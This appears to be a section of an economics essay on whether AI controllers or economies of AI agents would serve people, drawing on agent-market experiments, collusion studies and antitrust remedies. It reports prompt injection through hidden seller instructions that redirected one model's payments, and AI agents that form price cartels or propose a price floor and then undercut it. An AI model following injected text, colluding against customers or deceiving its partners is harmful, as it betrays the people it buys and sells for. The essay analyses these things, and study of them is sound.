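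A controller that did not care about people would also have simpler calculations to do. Much of the range of products in any modern economy exists because people have different tastes and bodies. If the controller needed only a tenth as many kinds of goods, the computing time would fall by a factor of about 3,000 under Shalizi's formula.

The paperclip maximiser would still face part of the knowledge problem. It would have to discover better ways to make steel, deal with broken machines, and avoid making the same mistake in every factory at once, and it might do all this badly. But the lack of market prices for lamps and motors would not hinder it, because it wouldn't be trying to learn what people thought of them. So the arguments of Mises and Hayek apply most strongly to a controller that means well, and give much less reason to expect a controller that doesn't mean well to fail.

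A controller that aims at a crude measure of welfare falls between these two. If its objective is to raise people's average reported satisfaction, it may find that drugs and pleasant virtual worlds do this with far fewer resources than better houses or interesting work. It would need information about which drugs work, but very little about what people would have chosen for themselves. It could be efficient, and people might report that they were happy.

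People would have to influence the aims of such an AI early, while it still needed human welders and engineers and they could bargain with it. By the wage formula, even a worker with no other employer would then receive $40 of the $100 she helped to produce. Once robots could do her job nearly as well, she would receive $2.50, and any say she had over the AI's aims would probably shrink in much the same way.

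## Would an economy of many AI agents avoid the loss?

If the harm comes from having a single owner, the obvious remedy is to keep many owners and let each use AI. People and firms would have AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping or investing with little supervision, and the agents would trade with one another. There would still be prices, but how well they reflected scarcity and demand would depend on how separate the agents really were.

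### What prices need

A price carries information when four conditions hold. The traders own different things, so a sale transfers something from one to another. They have different aims, since otherwise they would have nothing to bargain over. Whoever decides on a trade bears the loss if it goes badly. And people are free to refuse a deal or start a rival business, so a seller who asks too much loses customers.

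Agents built on one model could meet all four conditions. If Anna's agent spends her money on what she wants, and Ben's does the same for him, it hardly matters that both run the same software. The problem is that agents make mistakes, because none knows its owner's wishes exactly. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that these mistakes leave market prices unaffected only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

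Suppose 10,000 agents should each buy 10 kilograms of coffee, and each buys a kilogram too much or too little. If the errors are independent, the total will typically be off by about 100 kilograms, or 0.1 per cent. If the agents are all copies that err in the same direction, it will be off by 10 per cent. If they all buy too much, the price of coffee will rise and growers will plant more than people want. The owners would eventually notice the unused coffee and correct their agents, but people under a single controller could not correct it.

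An agent also loses nothing when it spends its owner's money badly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to change this with agents that are independent of any human operator, own property and bear their own costs. Hadfield and Koh discuss a legal version, in which people could sue an agent in its own name and a court could seize its assets. These agents would have something to lose, but they would also be owners with their own aims. If they came to own most of the economy, prices might accurately reflect what was scarce for the agents' purposes but be a poor guide to what people needed.

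### Proposals for an agent economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents trade. They classify such economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily events inside affect the human economy. They think we are heading towards one that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. In 2010, automated trading helped to cause a sudden collapse in share prices known as the "flash crash", and they worry about a similar crash with effects far beyond the stock market.

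Tomašev and colleagues suggest a special currency for agents. Suppose two assistants want the same holiday flat for their owners. One lets the other have it in return for some of the currency, which it later spends on something its owner cares about more. Regulators could control how people exchange this currency for ordinary money, so that a crash among the agents would do less damage to the human economy. But the researchers admit that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless. They also propose "mission economies", markets that direct agents towards collective goals. Somebody would have to choose those goals, as with a planner's objective function.

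Other writers hope that AI agents will lower the cost of bargaining enough for people to settle disputes that now need a government. Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and his neighbours could reach an efficient deal by themselves if negotiating cost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of finding partners and making contracts. Séb Krier (2025), in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal agents that negotiate over harms like pollution for everyone affected.

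The coal plant discussed earlier does $30 of damage with each megawatt-hour, and clean power would cost only $15 more. If the damage falls on 3,000 households, each loses one cent per megawatt-hour, too little to be worth a meeting. Their agents could arrange a joint payment for clean power in seconds. But however easy negotiation becomes, each household would still gain by having its agent claim that it didn't mind the smoke, so that the others would pay.

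Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, argue for decentralised superintelligence. Following Hayek, they claim that a single system could run society well only with "a spy in every cafe" and perhaps a probe in every brain. They want to train a separate AI on each person's own knowledge, so that people keep control of that knowledge and continue to earn from it. But an AI that has learned somebody's tacit knowledge may no longer need that person, and whoever stores the AI may be able to copy it. Drago and Laine also concede that an AI could take over the world without being able to run it well.

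### Agents in trial markets

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. AI shoppers looked for Mexican food or building contractors, and AI sellers answered their questions. The larger version had 100 shoppers and 300 sellers. An order was worth twice its average price to the shopper, but only if it was complete and the seller offered everything else the shopper had asked for, such as parking. A shopper who paid $10 for a meal worth $22 would gain $12, but would lose the $10 if it had asked for parking and the restaurant had none.

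When the shoppers received a list of the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When an ordinary search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Every model also accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A restaurant in this market would gain more by answering a second sooner than by lowering its price. Some models were also easy to deceive. Hidden instructions in a seller's description often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to that seller, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt to deceive it. These models date from 2025, and later ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

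In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude sold real goods from a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. A human shopkeeper would have run out of money, but Anthropic kept the shop open, much as socialist governments kept failing factories open. Newer models and better tools later made most weeks profitable.

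Anthropic also made a second agent chief executive. This agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

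For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each got $100 and an agent to trade their belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without further instructions. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. (One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.)

The company secretly ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. A price that depends so much on the negotiator is a less reliable measure of the bicycle's value.

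People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. The freedom to refuse an offer or change agents protects people only if they can tell that they are doing badly.

### Prices that stay high

Even skilled buyers can't get a low price if the sellers' agents avoid competing. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other over many thousands of rounds. Although the programs could not communicate and each learned only from its own profits, they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Each had learned to avoid undercutting because it would start a price war.

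Hadfield and Koh cite similar evidence from German petrol stations, which began using pricing software in 2017. They also describe research by Abada and Lambin (2023) suggesting that such programs may simply experiment too little to discover the gains from undercutting. Forcing them to experiment moved prices towards the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues (2024) found that agents based on the language model GPT-4 quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that agents in simulated auctions negotiated minimum prices and took turns winning profitable trades. By its measure, seriously illegal conduct occurred in 75 per cent of games with Grok 4 and 32 per cent with Claude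 Sonnet 4.

Andon Labs, which helped to run Anthropic's shop, also has models compete in simulated vending-machine businesses. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than its predecessors. But the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a different Anthropic model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its other business simulations.

In a contest in July 2026, all the machines were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026). Sol finished with a balance of about $7,400, against $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

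If three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them at $2.15, and each bottle costs $1.50 to supply, each machine sells 30 and earns $19.50. A machine that charges $2.14 might sell all 90 and earn $57.60. Repeated undercutting benefits customers by pushing the price towards $1.50. Copies that aimed only to maximize their combined profit would have no reason to undercut one another, so their cartel would hold.

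Even a cartel's prices carry some information, since it will usually charge more when its drinks cost more wholesale. But a customer who would pay $1.80 goes without a drink that cost the seller only $1.50. American and European law bans agreements to fix prices, and that ban would cover a human version of Sol's proposal. The law generally allows firms to watch their rivals and match their prices without an agreement, so the high prices Calvano's programs learned to charge would probably be legal.

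### Competition that favours machines

Competition could also fail people without collusion. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy whose machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software controls how its output is divided between the two, and new machines inherit that software, sometimes with small errors.

Suppose a machine makes three units of output, uses one to replace itself and leaves two for people. An error creates a variant that uses 1.01 units for new machines and leaves 1.99. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the variant multiplies 1 per cent faster in each generation. It could start as one machine in a thousand and be as common as the original after about 700 generations. By then, further errors might have produced variants that left people even less.

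In practice, buyers can only observe how machines perform, which is an imperfect guide to the software. If they understood the software perfectly, they would pay less for the variant and it would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that as an error gets smaller, the market's penalty for it shrinks much faster than the advantage it gives. As an invented example, suppose an error of size *x* gives an advantage of *x* and a penalty of 10*x*². An error of 0.2 has a penalty of 0.4 and dies out, but an error of 0.05 has a penalty of only 0.025 and spreads. Better monitoring might raise the 10 to 1,000, but errors below 0.001 would still spread. The only stable outcome in the model is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

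This is a serious objection to the idea that competition will keep AI useful to people, but the result depends on errors passing unchecked from one machine to the next. A firm can compare a copy of a program with the original bit by bit, without understanding either. That check doesn't work when an AI trains a new AI, because the new one is supposed to be different. Consumers also have almost no role in the model, whereas real people might intervene long before they had nothing left to consume. A single controller could have the same problem with its own machines, though without rivals it could take longer to inspect them.

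Rivalry can also make companies less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger. Even if every team were equally careful, with 20 developers that each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would be an 18 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Having many developers is safer if each disaster harms only the developer's own customers, but not if any one disaster could harm everybody.

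Some people in the AI industry want help to slow down. City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a letter about pacing development, and that the heads of many major companies have asked for government assistance. Its author, Adam Thierer, opposes giving governments major new powers over AI because he thinks they would repeat the central planners' mistake. He also asks whose values an official version of alignment would follow. That question is worth asking of any body that would choose the aims of every AI, but it is a weaker objection to a rule requiring developers to test their systems before release.

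### Keeping owners separate

AI may make large firms cheaper to run, so an economy that starts with many owners may end up with fewer. Governments already have some ways to prevent this, though lawmakers designed few of them for AI.

American and European authorities can block mergers that would substantially reduce competition. But as Dai noted, they might allow mergers between companies in different industries, and merger law does not stop a company from growing by building its own factories. Stricter rules would also block some mergers that would have lowered costs.

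Structural separation keeps a company out of its customers' or suppliers' business. European rules separate the running of electricity grids from power generation, and in 1984 a legal settlement split the Bell System into a long-distance company and seven regional ones. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that keeps AI developers out of the industries they supply.

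Separation can leave both customers and companies worse off if each company is a monopolist, because each adds its own markup. Suppose people buy 100 − *p* smart lamps a day at a price of *p* dollars, and a lamp costs $20 to make. A monopolist that made both the lamp and its AI would charge $60, sell 40 and earn $1,600. If a separate monopolist supplied the AI, it would charge the lamp maker $40 a lamp. The lamp maker would then charge $80 and sell only 20, and the two companies would earn $1,200 between them. Competition between AI suppliers would prevent the extra markup, so separation works best where there are several of them.

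Interoperability, the ability of different companies' systems to work together, lets a customer's agent deal with any seller. Bansal and colleagues designed their market to prevent "walled gardens", in which agents can trade only within one company's system. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to open some services to competitors. It covers virtual assistants but has no separate category for AI models. Interoperability also requires companies to agree on common standards. These are slower to change than one company's own system, and a flaw in a standard affects everybody who uses it.

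Data portability makes it easier to switch companies. Since 2018, European law has let people transfer the personal data they have given one company to another. This right does not cover what the company has inferred from the data. An assistant that has spent ten years learning its owner's tastes would hold mostly inferences, so someone who changed assistants might have to start again. Extending the right to inferences would help, but it would also let a new company, or a thief, obtain an intimate description of a person in one step.

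The most direct protection would be for many people and institutions to own the computers on which AI runs, since an owner can refuse to run somebody else's AI. No American or European law requires this, although public programmes in both places give researchers some computing time. If ten owners each had a tenth of the world's computing power, none could train as large a model as a single owner of all of it could, and they might waste much of it repeating one another's work. They could agree by contract to pool their machines for a large project, and each could take its share back when the contract ended.
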